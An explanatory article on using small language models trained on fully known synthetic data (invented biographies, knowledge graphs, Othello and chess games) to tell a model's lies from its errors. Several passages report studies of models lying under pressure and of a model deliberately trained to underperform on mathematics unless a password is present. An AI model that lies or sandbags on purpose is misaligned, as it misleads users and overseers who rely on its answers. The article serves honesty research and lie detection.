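# Small language models trained from scratch on fully known synthetic data as tests of honesty

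## What is a fully known training corpus, and what does it promise for the study of lying?

A fully known training corpus is text that a researcher has written or selected so that they can list every fact in it. Researchers train small language models, programs that learn to continue text, on these corpora and then compare what the models produce with the list. Researchers can't make this comparison for the large models in public use, because those models learned from text so vast and mixed that nobody can say with confidence which facts or errors it contained.

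This matters for the study of lying because a liar and an ignorant speaker may say the same false sentence. To tell them apart, we have to know what the speaker took to be true, and what a language model takes to be true depends first on what it could have learned.

### How text gets into a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (short words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. During training, the penalty at each position, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.61 when p is 0.01. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to lower the loss, and repeats this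 many thousands of times.

This loss does not measure whether a sentence is true. If half of the sentences about a man in a corpus give his birthplace as Porto and the other half give it as Lyon, a model minimizes its average loss by assigning each town a probability of one half, whichever town is correct.

Training from scratch means starting from random weights and using only the controlled corpus. A commercial model first goes through pretraining on an enormous collection of text and then through further training (fine-tuning) that turns it into an assistant. A researcher who fine-tunes such a model on invented biographies has a list of the new facts but not of the facts the model had already learned, whereas a model with random weights has not learned any.

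As the network turns input text into output probabilities, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect some property, such as truth, from these numbers. A common design takes the activations h at one layer, computes a weighted sum w·h + b, and converts the sum into a probability that the sentence is true. Researchers fit w and b on sentences whose truth they know, then test the probe on new ones. Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method's promises and shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge caution about what to conclude from the presence of information in a network. A successful truth probe shows that the activations differ between true and false sentences, but the model may not use that difference when it answers, which matters for any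 claim about what the model believes.

### What counts as a lie

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is actually false. A person who thinks the meeting is on Tuesday and says it is on Wednesday has lied, even if the meeting turns out to be on Wednesday.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put language models under pressure to say false things. They use three letters to distinguish lying from inaccuracy: S for the model's statement, B for its belief and T for the truth. A model is inaccurate when B differs from T. It lies when S differs from B and it intends the hearer to accept S. To obtain S, they first give the model a reason not to answer truthfully, for instance a role whose interests the truth would harm. To find B, they then ask the model directly about the same matter three times without pressure, and add two indirect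 questions where the answer is yes or no. If the answers disagree, they record no belief.

Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues therefore complain that many supposed tests of honesty reward a model for knowing things.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, drops the requirement that a lie be intended to deceive. Under its definition, a model that answers "Toronto" when asked to name the capital of France incorrectly has lied, although the answer is hardly meant to fool anyone. So has a model that can usually recall the right answer but momentarily fails to and gives a false one. A model that gives the same false answer across many different contexts has made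 a genuine mistake. Wang and colleagues chose this definition because it picks out the false statements that one could in principle catch with access to the model and no outside knowledge of the subject. Whether a lie also requires an intention to deceive remains in dispute.

Both definitions depend on B, the model's belief, which has to be inferred. Asking the model the same question repeatedly shows what belief it states, but a model trained to answer falsely might do so every time. Researchers can instead give the model a choice that depends on what it believes, and infer the belief from the choice. If a model calls a bridge safe but plans every route around it, the routes suggest that it doesn't believe its own answer. Researchers can also change the information given to the model and check whether its answer changes to match. Belief here means what the model holds to be true, as shown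 by its consistent answers, its internal state and how it uses that state. These kinds of evidence can conflict, and sometimes the right conclusion will be that the model has no settled belief.

A hallucination is a wrong answer that a model gives as if it knew, without holding a contrary belief. Many authors use the word more loosely, for any false output, whatever its cause.

### Why a large model's wrong answer is hard to classify

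Suppose a chatbot misstates the year in which a minor composer died. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) give three possible explanations for such an error. The fact may have been missing from the training text, the model may have seen it but failed to retain it, or the text may have contained a wrong date that the model learned. These three were enough for their subject, hallucination, but the study of lying needs a fourth, in which the model has learned the right year but gives another.

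With a pretrained model, all four usually stay open. Outside researchers seldom have access to the training text, and the model's behaviour is a poor guide to what it has retained. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it after reading the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four separate questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, yet could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without step-by-step reasoning. An observer would be wrong to take such a failure for ignorance, or to suspect a lie after seeing the model get the fact right elsewhere.

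Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, had already measured how often a model errs on questions it can demonstrably answer. They used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by present standards, and kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts. When they then altered the prompt, between 4 and 24 per cent of the answers were wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the alteration. The highest rates came from prompts that already contained other wrong answers, but even an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, together with a single worked example, led to errors on 4 to 12 per cent of the questions. These errors would hardly count as lying in ordinary usage, though they might under the definition of Wang and colleagues, which doesn't depend on whether the model was aware of the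 falsehood at the time. The phrase "the model knows better" therefore covers slips as well as assertions against belief.

The question itself may also change the belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. They think the instruction probably changed what Gemini believed it was. If so, its false statement about its identity was sincere. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario written by Ren and colleagues, in which a secret service agent conceals a security breach from the President. Gemini replied with a false assurance and a long description of the agent's posture and racing pulse, which suggests that it was writing fiction. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether an author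 lies when a character does, so such cases are of little use to a researcher who needs a collection of definite lies.

Researchers can train a model to give false answers and still be unsure whether it believes them. Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tested whether it believed its wrong answers. In one of several checks, they had the model write the user's next message. The simulated user objected to 77 per cent of the wrong solutions, but also to 40 per cent of the correct ones. The higher rate for wrong solutions suggests that the model knew of its errors, but the objections to correct solutions weaken that evidence. Wang and colleagues call their evidence on this point significant but not definitive.

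### A world of 1,000 people

A small example shows how much of this confusion a list of the training facts can remove. Suppose an experimenter invents 1,000 people and gives each a birthplace, a trade and an employer, which makes 3,000 facts. The birthplaces are drawn at random from fifty towns, so nothing else about a person predicts where they were born. The experimenter writes each fact in twenty different wordings and trains a small transformer from scratch on the resulting 60,000 sentences. One of the people is Tobias Renn, a welder born in Porto who works for Halden Shipping. After training, the experimenter types the beginning of a sentence about Renn's birthplace, and the model completes it with "Lyon" instead of "Porto".

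The experimenter can search the corpus to check whether the model ever saw the fact. Here the search finds it twenty times, which rules out the explanation that the model had never seen it. If the experimenter had withheld the birthplaces of a hundred people, including Renn, the search would have shown just as conclusively that the model could only guess. Such guesses can be overconfident. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on invented biographies gave overconfident answers about people absent from the training data, and did so as soon as they began to learn about the people in it.

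A second search, for sentences that place Renn's birth in Lyon, shows whether the corpus contained the falsehood. A clean corpus has no such sentences. But suppose the experimenter had planted false birthplaces for fifty people, including Renn, and removed the true ones. The corpus would then almost completely explain why the model answered "Lyon". The answer could still be luck, since a model that had learned nothing would name the planted town about once in fifty tries, but the experimenter can deal with this by checking all fifty people instead of one. A model that repeats a planted falsehood may have a false belief, but it is not lying.

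In the clean corpus, all twenty sentences about Renn's origin say Porto. If the model gives a different answer, it either failed to retain the fact or knows it and answers falsely anyway. The experimenter has to examine the model to tell which, because both explanations are consistent with everything the corpus says about Renn's origin.

An obvious first check is the probability that the model gave to Porto when it produced Lyon. If Porto received about 0.02, its share in an even spread over fifty towns, this wording, at least, elicited nothing specific to Renn. Across the whole population, a model that has learned only the list of towns will have an average loss of log 50, or 3.91, on the birthplace, and any model with a lower loss must have learned something about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues use a baseline of this kind, and they test each person with wordings that did not occur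 with that person in training, so the model can't succeed by repeating a training sentence.

The next step is to ask the model more questions about Renn. If it answers Lyon, then Turin, then Bergen, and never Porto, it most likely did not retain the fact, and "Lyon" was a hallucination. This happens to well-trained models too. Hron and colleagues' largest and longest-trained model still erred on about 5 per cent of what it had seen, which would be 150 of the 3,000 facts in the invented world. The conclusion that the model did not retain the fact is provisional, however. Calderon and colleagues found many facts that a model could produce in one setting but not in another, so a fact that does not appear under ten wordings of a question might appear under an eleventh.

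If instead the model answers Porto in nine wordings and Lyon in the tenth, it has stored the fact and its tenth answer contradicts it, but this doesn't prove that it lied. The tenth wording may just have been awkward, in which case the model made the kind of slip that Simhi and colleagues describe. To argue that it was more than a slip, the experimenter would have to show what in the tenth wording caused the false answer, and that the model still treated Porto as Renn's birthplace while answering Lyon. A probe for birthplaces could help. So could sentences whose continuation depends on the fact, such as ones about two people from the same town, but the experimenter has to plan these before training, because a small model can handle only the kinds of sentence that its corpus contained.

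### The kinds of controlled corpus

Real experiments use larger or different versions of this toy world. The biography corpus of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes 100,000 invented people in six sentences each, one for every attribute. Hron and colleagues use a knowledge graph, which stores real facts as subject, predicate and object and so removes almost all variation in wording. The corpus of *Emergent World Representations* (2022) consists of move lists from the board game Othello. The rules determine the board position after every move, though the text never states it. Other corpora contain falsehoods by design. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) gives every mathematical problem contradictory answers, one worked out correctly and one with an error. The arithmetic in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*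 (2023) comes from invented agents of differing reliability. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a small transformer trained on synthetic data first memorises and then develops an internal signal for truth.

In all of these, the experimenter knows the data completely. For any sentence about the invented world, they can say whether it is true there, how often the corpus asserted it and whether anything contradicted it. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, they know T, the truth, for every fact, and can read S, the model's statement, in its output. A lie is a mismatch between S and B, the model's belief, and knowing the data doesn't reveal B. It does provide many cases in which two of the four explanations are already settled, so repeated questions, probes and other tests of belief only have to distinguish the remaining two. Researchers can use these cases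 to measure how often such a test goes wrong before they rely on it with a model whose training text nobody can list.

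## If a fact is in the training data, does the model know it?

A language model can reproduce a training sentence word for word and still fail to answer a simple question about its content. Experiments on invented biographies suggest that this happens because the model has stored the text in a form it can't use to answer questions. This complicates the study of lying on a controlled corpus, because the failure can look like a lie. For example, a model might correctly complete Tobias Renn's biography with "Porto" but answer "Lyon" when someone asks where he was born.

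### One fixed biography per person

In their series *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. They drew the first five independently at random, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. The city of work is always the city of the employer's headquarters.

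A program picks each of a biography's six sentences from about fifty templates. One of the people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. In the simplest version of the corpus, each person has one biography, which gives the name only at the start, and all biographies present the attributes in the same order.

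Allen-Zhu and Li trained a transformer with 124 million parameters from scratch on all 100,000 biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", along with the answers, and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the model what a question looks like, but it had to answer the test questions from what it had retained from the biographies.

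When the model read a biography up to the point where an attribute began, it predicted the attribute's first token with more than 99 per cent accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly, averaged over the six attributes, and even this figure overstates how well it could recall the facts. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, were right 33 per cent of the time and so account for 5.5 of the 9.7 points. A model could also score up to 2.3 points by always giving New York as the city of work, since 13.7 per cent of the companies have their headquarters there.

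More computing power did not help. A model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after 1,350 passes through the biographies. The fine-tuning does not seem to have overwritten the biographies either, because accuracy on the test questions rose only slightly when Allen-Zhu and Li used a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights almost unchanged.

Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent when each person had five biographies, with different templates and a different sentence order in each. The architecture and training settings stayed the same. Five biographies that varied only in wording gave 41 per cent, and five that varied only in the order of their six sentences gave 70 per cent, so both kinds of variation contributed.

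### Where the model keeps the fact

To find the reason, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the trained models and paused just before each attribute. At every pause they trained a probe on the activations of the last layer to predict all six attributes, including those that the biography had not yet mentioned. (They also let the probe make a small adjustment to the model's input layer, and so call it nearly linear.)

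In the model trained on fixed biographies, the probe could name the employer about 2 per cent of the time at the early pauses, hardly better than guessing. At the pause immediately before the employer's name, it succeeded almost every time. The model had linked Meta Platforms to the text before it, including the combination of Anya Briar Forger's birthday and university, rather than to her name. A question about Forger's employer contains her name and none of that text, so it includes nothing the model had linked to the company.

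With five varied and reordered biographies per person, the probe could read all six attributes with nearly 100 per cent accuracy before any of them had appeared. This makes sense because the birth date and the university sometimes come before the employer and sometimes after it, while the name always comes first. A link from the name to the employer is therefore the only one that can help the model lower its loss in every biography.

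A stricter probe was given only a person's full name. Across versions of the corpus, its accuracy closely tracked the models' accuracy on questions. This agreement is useful evidence because one measurement uses the models' activations and the other uses their answers. The result also shows how a fact about the text can mislead an experimenter about what the model knows. Anyone who had tested the fixed-biography model by giving it the first half of a biography would have wrongly concluded that it knew where everyone worked.

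If only part of the order of facts is fixed, the model's recall can still depend partly on that order. In one corpus, Allen-Zhu and Li kept the birth date ahead of the birthplace and shuffled the other facts as far as they could without breaking up this pair or two similar pairs. The probe then predicted the birthplace much better once the birth date had appeared. An experimenter who wants the model to tie facts to people therefore has to vary the whole order of the facts as well as the wording.

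Facts also became accessible without any rewording of the biographies when training included questions about half of the people from the start, alongside everyone's biographies. The model then correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this with studying to pass a test, because the model first learned the answers and only later connected them with the biographies.

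The other change added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to a corpus with one biography of each original person. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities alone, accuracy on the original people was 86.8 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent without the celebrities. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect. Whether a model can answer a question about Forger therefore depends partly on how the corpus describes other people.

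### Retrieving a fact and using it

Under the previous section's definition of belief, one sign that someone believes a fact is that they can use it. Someone who believes that Forger was born in October should be able to say whether she was born in an even-numbered month. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tested whether models trained on the varied biographies could use facts in this way. The models were again given examples about some people and tested on others.

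Models sometimes had trouble retrieving a fact unless they stated related facts first. A model could give a full date of birth correctly but struggle when asked only for the year. The biographies write the year after the month and day, and the model seemed to need to produce those first. For some corpora, it could likewise name the employer and then the city of work, but failed when it had to give the city first.

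When models had to answer directly, they failed to tell whether someone was born in an even month, even if they could state everyone's birth month with perfect accuracy and had seen 25,000 worked examples. That should be far more than enough to learn to sort twelve months into two groups. They also did barely better than chance at comparisons that required ranking 100 possible values, such as subjects of study, after 2.5 million examples. They could do both tasks if they first wrote down the relevant facts, a procedure known as chain of thought.

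A model that could supply Forger's birth date and birthplace could not supply the name when given that date and place. Allen-Zhu and Li report virtually zero accuracy on these reverse searches, whatever the prompt, training method or model size, unless the training text gave the attributes before the name. Other researchers found the same effect at about the same time and called it the reversal curse. The name comes first in these biographies, and training rewards only the prediction of what comes next, so the model is trained to go from "Anya Briar Forger" to "Princeton" but not from "Princeton" to the name.

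Allen-Zhu and Li found similar failures in GPT-4 and Llama-3 as late as May 2024, and took this as a sign that larger models would not easily overcome them. Calderon and colleagues' results partly support this, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could recall many facts only after reasoning step by step. But they also show that a system that can reason before it answers is much less limited than the small models in these experiments, which have to answer at once.

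A model's failure to use a fact is weak evidence that it doesn't know the fact. If a model gives Forger's birth month correctly under every wording but can't classify the month as even or odd, that failure doesn't indicate uncertainty about the month. Success in using a fact is still good evidence that the model knows it. Experimenters can test what a model believes by looking at the conclusions it draws, but only if it can draw conclusions of that kind from facts it is known to have.

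### How many facts fit into a model

A model may also fail because it has no room. Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* measures room in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. To count the bits that a model has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li look at how much better it predicts the names and attributes in its corpus than a model with no knowledge of these people would. They divide the total by the number of parameters, P, to get a capacity ratio:

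R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The loss on names is p₁, and p₂ is the total loss on a person's attributes. If a model knows nothing about the attributes, p₂ equals the natural logarithm of S₀ and the second term is zero. If it predicts all of them with certainty, p₂ is zero and the second term reaches its maximum, N log₂ S₀. Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so the best it can do is give each of the N real names a probability of 1/N, which makes the first term N log₂(N₀/N).

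The option counts for the biographies make it possible to work this out for the population of 100,000.

| What the model has to learn | Options | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|
| Which names are in use | 160,000,000 possible names for 100,000 people | 10.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Date of birth | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birthplace | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject of study | 100 | 6.64 |
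| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | follows from the employer | 0 |

Each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits, or 58.2 with the name, so the whole population contains about 5.8 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about populations of 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training (1,000 exposures), the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly all the facts if these amounted to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. At these rates, a model would need about 2.9 million parameters to store the facts about the 100,000 people after 1,000 exposures, and 5.8 million after 100.

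Lack of capacity does not explain the 9.7 per cent. Even at 1 bit per parameter, the model with 124 million parameters could store more than twenty times the information in the biographies. Storing information, by this measure, also does not guarantee that a model can answer questions about it. Models that saw one unvarying biography of each person 1,000 times stored only slightly less than 2 bits per parameter, although questions can extract almost nothing from models trained this way. The measure counts any information that lowers the loss on biographies, so it fully counts a fact that the model can produce only when given the preceding sentences.

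Whether a model learns a fact also depends on the rest of the corpus, not just on how often the fact appears. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk. This reduced the model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact occurred 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each occurred 1,000 times. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model was not told that these passages were worth retaining, but it learned to treat them differently from the junk.

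### Knowledge and false confidence arrive together

Zucchet and colleagues adapted the biographies to track learning during training. They put the person's name in every sentence, before the attribute, and wrote 25 templates for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 templates in training and kept 5 for testing.

Learning went through three phases. Very early on, the model learned which values each attribute can take and how common they are, so it would complete a sentence about a birthplace with some city. Its loss then stopped falling, at the baseline for a model that knows nothing about individuals. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the corpus. The model began to connect particular people with particular attributes only after the plateau.

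Transformers use a mechanism called attention to select which earlier tokens to draw on at each position. During the plateau, the loss barely moved, but the model drew more and more on the name when it was about to predict an attribute. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues recorded a model's attention patterns at several stages of training and imposed them on a new model trained from scratch. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. It seems that the model first has to learn to attend to the name, and that it retains little from the facts it sees before then. This may also be part of why celebrities help, since a few frequent names let the model learn this attention pattern sooner.

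The overconfident answers about people absent from the training data also appear in the third phase. Zucchet and colleagues measured the loss on 16,000 such people and found that it rose above the plateau level shortly after the plateau ended. It would have stayed at that level if the model had predicted the overall distribution of values for unknown names.

A loss above the baseline means that the model is confident and wrong. In the invented world with fifty towns, the baseline is 3.91. Suppose the model is given an unknown name, assigns a probability of 0.9 to an arbitrary town, such as Lyon, and divides the rest evenly among the other 49. Its average loss is then about 6.1. The model will answer "Lyon" and probably keep doing so when the question is reworded, so consistent answers alone can't show that it learned anything about the person.

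On average, the model gave its most likely answer a lower probability for unknown people than for known ones. Zucchet and colleagues take this as a sign that hallucinations of this kind are detectable to some extent. But the difference is between group averages, so it doesn't make it safe to judge a single answer by its confidence.

A model can also lose facts it has learned. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the loss but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people already in the corpus caused no such collapse. This is a serious problem for experiments that teach a model facts and then fine-tune it to misstate them, because a model that gives false answers afterwards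 may have lost the facts.

### Real facts that occur once per pass

Hron and colleagues train models under harsher conditions, on a knowledge graph whose facts come from a Google database. Each fact occurs exactly once in every pass through the corpus, so the model doesn't get the help of seeing it restated in different words. The model sees a subject and a predicate, such as an album and the relation "has the track", and has to complete the object. Because the subject always comes first, the model never has to answer from the middle of a biography.

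Hron and colleagues trained models with between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The error rate mentioned earlier, about 5 per cent on seen facts, comes from the largest model after its longest training on 1 per cent of the graph, or about 6.5 million facts. Models needed 20 or more passes through the training data to get close to their lowest possible error rate, whereas large language models usually see their training text once or a few times. For a given model size and number of passes, training on a larger share of the graph led to more errors, since there was more to memorise.

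Those errors did not all come from missing knowledge. A setting called temperature controls how the program chooses the next token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1 it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so an answer with a probability of 0.05 turns up about once in twenty tries. At 0 it always picks the most likely token. When Hron and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the error rate fell from about 5 to about 1.5 per cent. So in most of the cases where the model had gone wrong, its most likely answer was correct, but the random draw had picked another.

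A sampling error can look much like a lie, because the model gives the right answer the highest probability but outputs a different one. The wrong answer was picked by chance, though, and the model's state is no different from when the right one is picked. An experimenter can avoid the confusion by looking at the probabilities. Sampling at the lower temperature has a drawback when a question has several correct answers, such as who wrote a multi-author paper, because the model then produces fewer of them. Hron and colleagues point out that a model can always reduce its errors by claiming less.

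Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts outside the training data, but some models still got many of these facts right. Real facts are related to each other, so a model may guess a singer's language from her country. A correct answer about a real fact is therefore weaker evidence of storage than a correct answer about Anya Briar Forger, whose birthplace nobody could infer from other facts. Training for more passes over the same corpus improved recall but made models worse at guessing unseen facts, most clearly at a temperature of 0.

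### Producing an answer and recognising one

The evidence so far comes mostly from models that had to produce an answer. A model can also be given a proposed answer and asked whether it is right. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compared the two formats on 150 invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The researchers fine-tuned eight existing models on ten paraphrases of each fact, rather than training models from scratch. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families and had roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

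For each fact, the model had to name the cure, accept the right cure when someone proposed it, and reject a wrong one. Davidson and colleagues scored recognition as the average of the scores on the last two tasks, so that a model that always says yes gets 50 per cent. The choice of wrong answer matters, because rejecting an obviously wrong one, such as "banana" for the capital of France, shows very little about whether the model knows the fact.

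All eight models could recognise facts before they could produce them. For a time, a model could tell the right cure from a wrong one but could not name it. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly and then levelled off. Large commercial models show the same pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score half of the time, but it accepted the correct score in 80 per cent of cases and rejected a false one in 88 per cent. An experimenter who only asks models to produce answers will therefore overlook facts that the models have partly retained.

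Recognition can also fail when facts change. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned one answer and trained them on paraphrases with a different answer. The models then produced the new answer, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was false, so the models had no direct training signal to reject it.

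A model may produce the new answer to a question but accept both the new answer and the old one. Its own answers suggest that it believes the new one, but what it accepts suggests that it believes both or has no settled belief. Accepting the old answer doesn't show that the model is lying when it gives the new one, because a liar takes their own statement to be false, and this model accepts its own statement. A more telling test is whether a model rejects a claim it has just made when someone else makes it.

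It remains unclear whether small models trained from scratch behave the same way. The models in this experiment had already learned to answer questions and to be agreeable, and a tendency to say yes could explain part of the result with the old answers. Davidson and colleagues took steps against that tendency, but they describe a direct test during pretraining as an open task. A model trained only on biographies would not have learned what "Is this correct?" means, so its corpus would have to include such questions from the beginning, about people other than those in the test.

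### When a listed fact counts as a stored fact

The experimenter's list gives Tobias Renn's birthplace as Porto. The experimenter has to show that the model retained this fact before treating the answer "Lyon" as anything worse than an error. The experiments above suggest what that requires.

The prompt should contain only Renn's name and the kind of fact wanted. If it includes anything else from his biography, the model may be completing a familiar passage, as the fixed-biography models did. The wording should be one that never appeared with Renn in training, and the model's most likely answer should be Porto under several such wordings. A sampled answer isn't enough, because it can differ from the most likely one by chance. If the model has never learned to answer questions, the experimenter can instead use the beginning of a sentence or a probe given only the name.

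A model can also give a correct answer by guessing, and the experimenter can estimate how often by withholding some people's birthplaces from the corpus. Suppose the model names the right town for 855 of 900 people in the corpus and for 2 of the 100 whose birthplaces were withheld. With fifty equally common towns, guessing would produce a rate of 2 in 100, and only about one of the 855 correct answers is likely to be a guess. The estimate is less reliable when one value is much more common than the others, as New York is among the cities of work, and even less reliable for real facts that a model could infer.

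If the model can judge proposed answers, it should accept Porto and reject other towns from the same list of fifty. Any other town that the corpus ever gives as Renn's birthplace should be checked separately. If the model accepts both that town and Porto, it has retained the fact but has no settled belief about it, so the case is unsuitable for a study of lying.

These tests apply only to the set of weights on which they were run. If the experimenter later fine-tunes the model, to make it answer falsely or for any other reason, they have to repeat the tests on the new weights, under conditions that give the model no reason to answer falsely. The tests should not require the model to identify Renn from his birthplace, or to say without intermediate steps whether Porto comes before Lyon in the alphabet. Models fail at tasks like these even with facts they can state correctly, so this requirement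 would exclude many stored facts from the list.

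## Does a model trained on game moves believe anything about the board?

A model can answer questions about Tobias Renn's birthplace by linking his name to Porto, because the birthplace never changes. The position in a board game changes with every move, so a model that sees only the moves has to work out the position to keep track of the board. Researchers can test belief here more directly than by asking repeated questions, because they can look for the position in the model's activations, alter it, and see whether the predicted moves change to match.

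*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for such studies, but the best-known experiment uses a simpler game, Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change to the player's colour, so the same disc can change colour several times in a game.

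In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and the model was given no information about the board's layout, such as that C4 is next to B4. On new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and trained the model again. Its error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent on sequences it had never seen.

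### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Calling every square empty would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. A linear probe was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than its 27 per cent error on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent.

The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe of this second kind could in principle compute the position itself from a record of the moves. But the same probe was wrong about 25 per cent of the time on the untrained network, whose activations also carry some record of the moves. The trained model must therefore have done most of the computation.

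To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. Suppose that E6 is white after a certain series of moves. They fed the moves to the model, paused partway through its computation, and adjusted the activations x at the last move until the probe read E6 as black:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss when the desired board is treated as the correct answer, and α sets the size of each step. Each step changes only the activations and leaves the probe's weights fixed. Changing the activations at one layer was not enough, because later layers also use unaltered activations from earlier moves and can restore the old disc. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the adjustment at every later layer before the model predicted a move.

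The error count compares the model's N most likely moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, adding the illegal moves it included to the legal ones it left out. Judged against the altered board, the model's original predictions contained 2.68 errors on average, and its predictions after the intervention contained 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned the legal moves on those boards from any game, so it seems to derive them from the state of the squares.

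### The wrong colours

The linear probe had failed because of the labels it was trained to predict. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained model and labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. A linear probe for these labels classified 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly, while one for black and white stayed at about 75 per cent. The direction in the activations that represents "mine" corresponds to black on Black's turns and white on White's, so no single weighted sum of the activations can give a disc's colour on both players' turns.

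The new labels also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc from the model's representation of the board, with 0.02 errors.

An experimenter who had tried only the linear probe for black and white could reasonably have concluded that the model barely tracked the board. That conclusion would have been wrong, and nothing in the result would have shown it. A failed probe rules out only one way of encoding a property. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones could fail in the same way if the model instead encoded whether a sentence agrees with the current speaker's other sentences. Nanda and colleagues describe this danger as "projecting our preconceptions".

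They also found that the model does not always seem to need the board. From about the thirtieth move on, it often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the complete position. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet interventions on the board still worked in this half of the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. An intervention therefore shows that information can change the output, but the model may have another way to reach the same answer. If an experimenter finds the right board in the activations and an illegal move in the output, the model may not have used the board.

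### Human games and 99 per cent of squares

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the same techniques gave poor results on a second Othello model, trained on human games instead of random ones. Karvonen suspected that the human Othello collection, with fewer than 150,000 games, was too small, and trained transformers of 25 and 50 million parameters on 16 million human chess games. The larger model made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. Linear probes, which classified each square as having one of thirteen possible contents, identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in the larger model and 99.1 per cent in the smaller one, compared with about 75 per cent in untrained networks.

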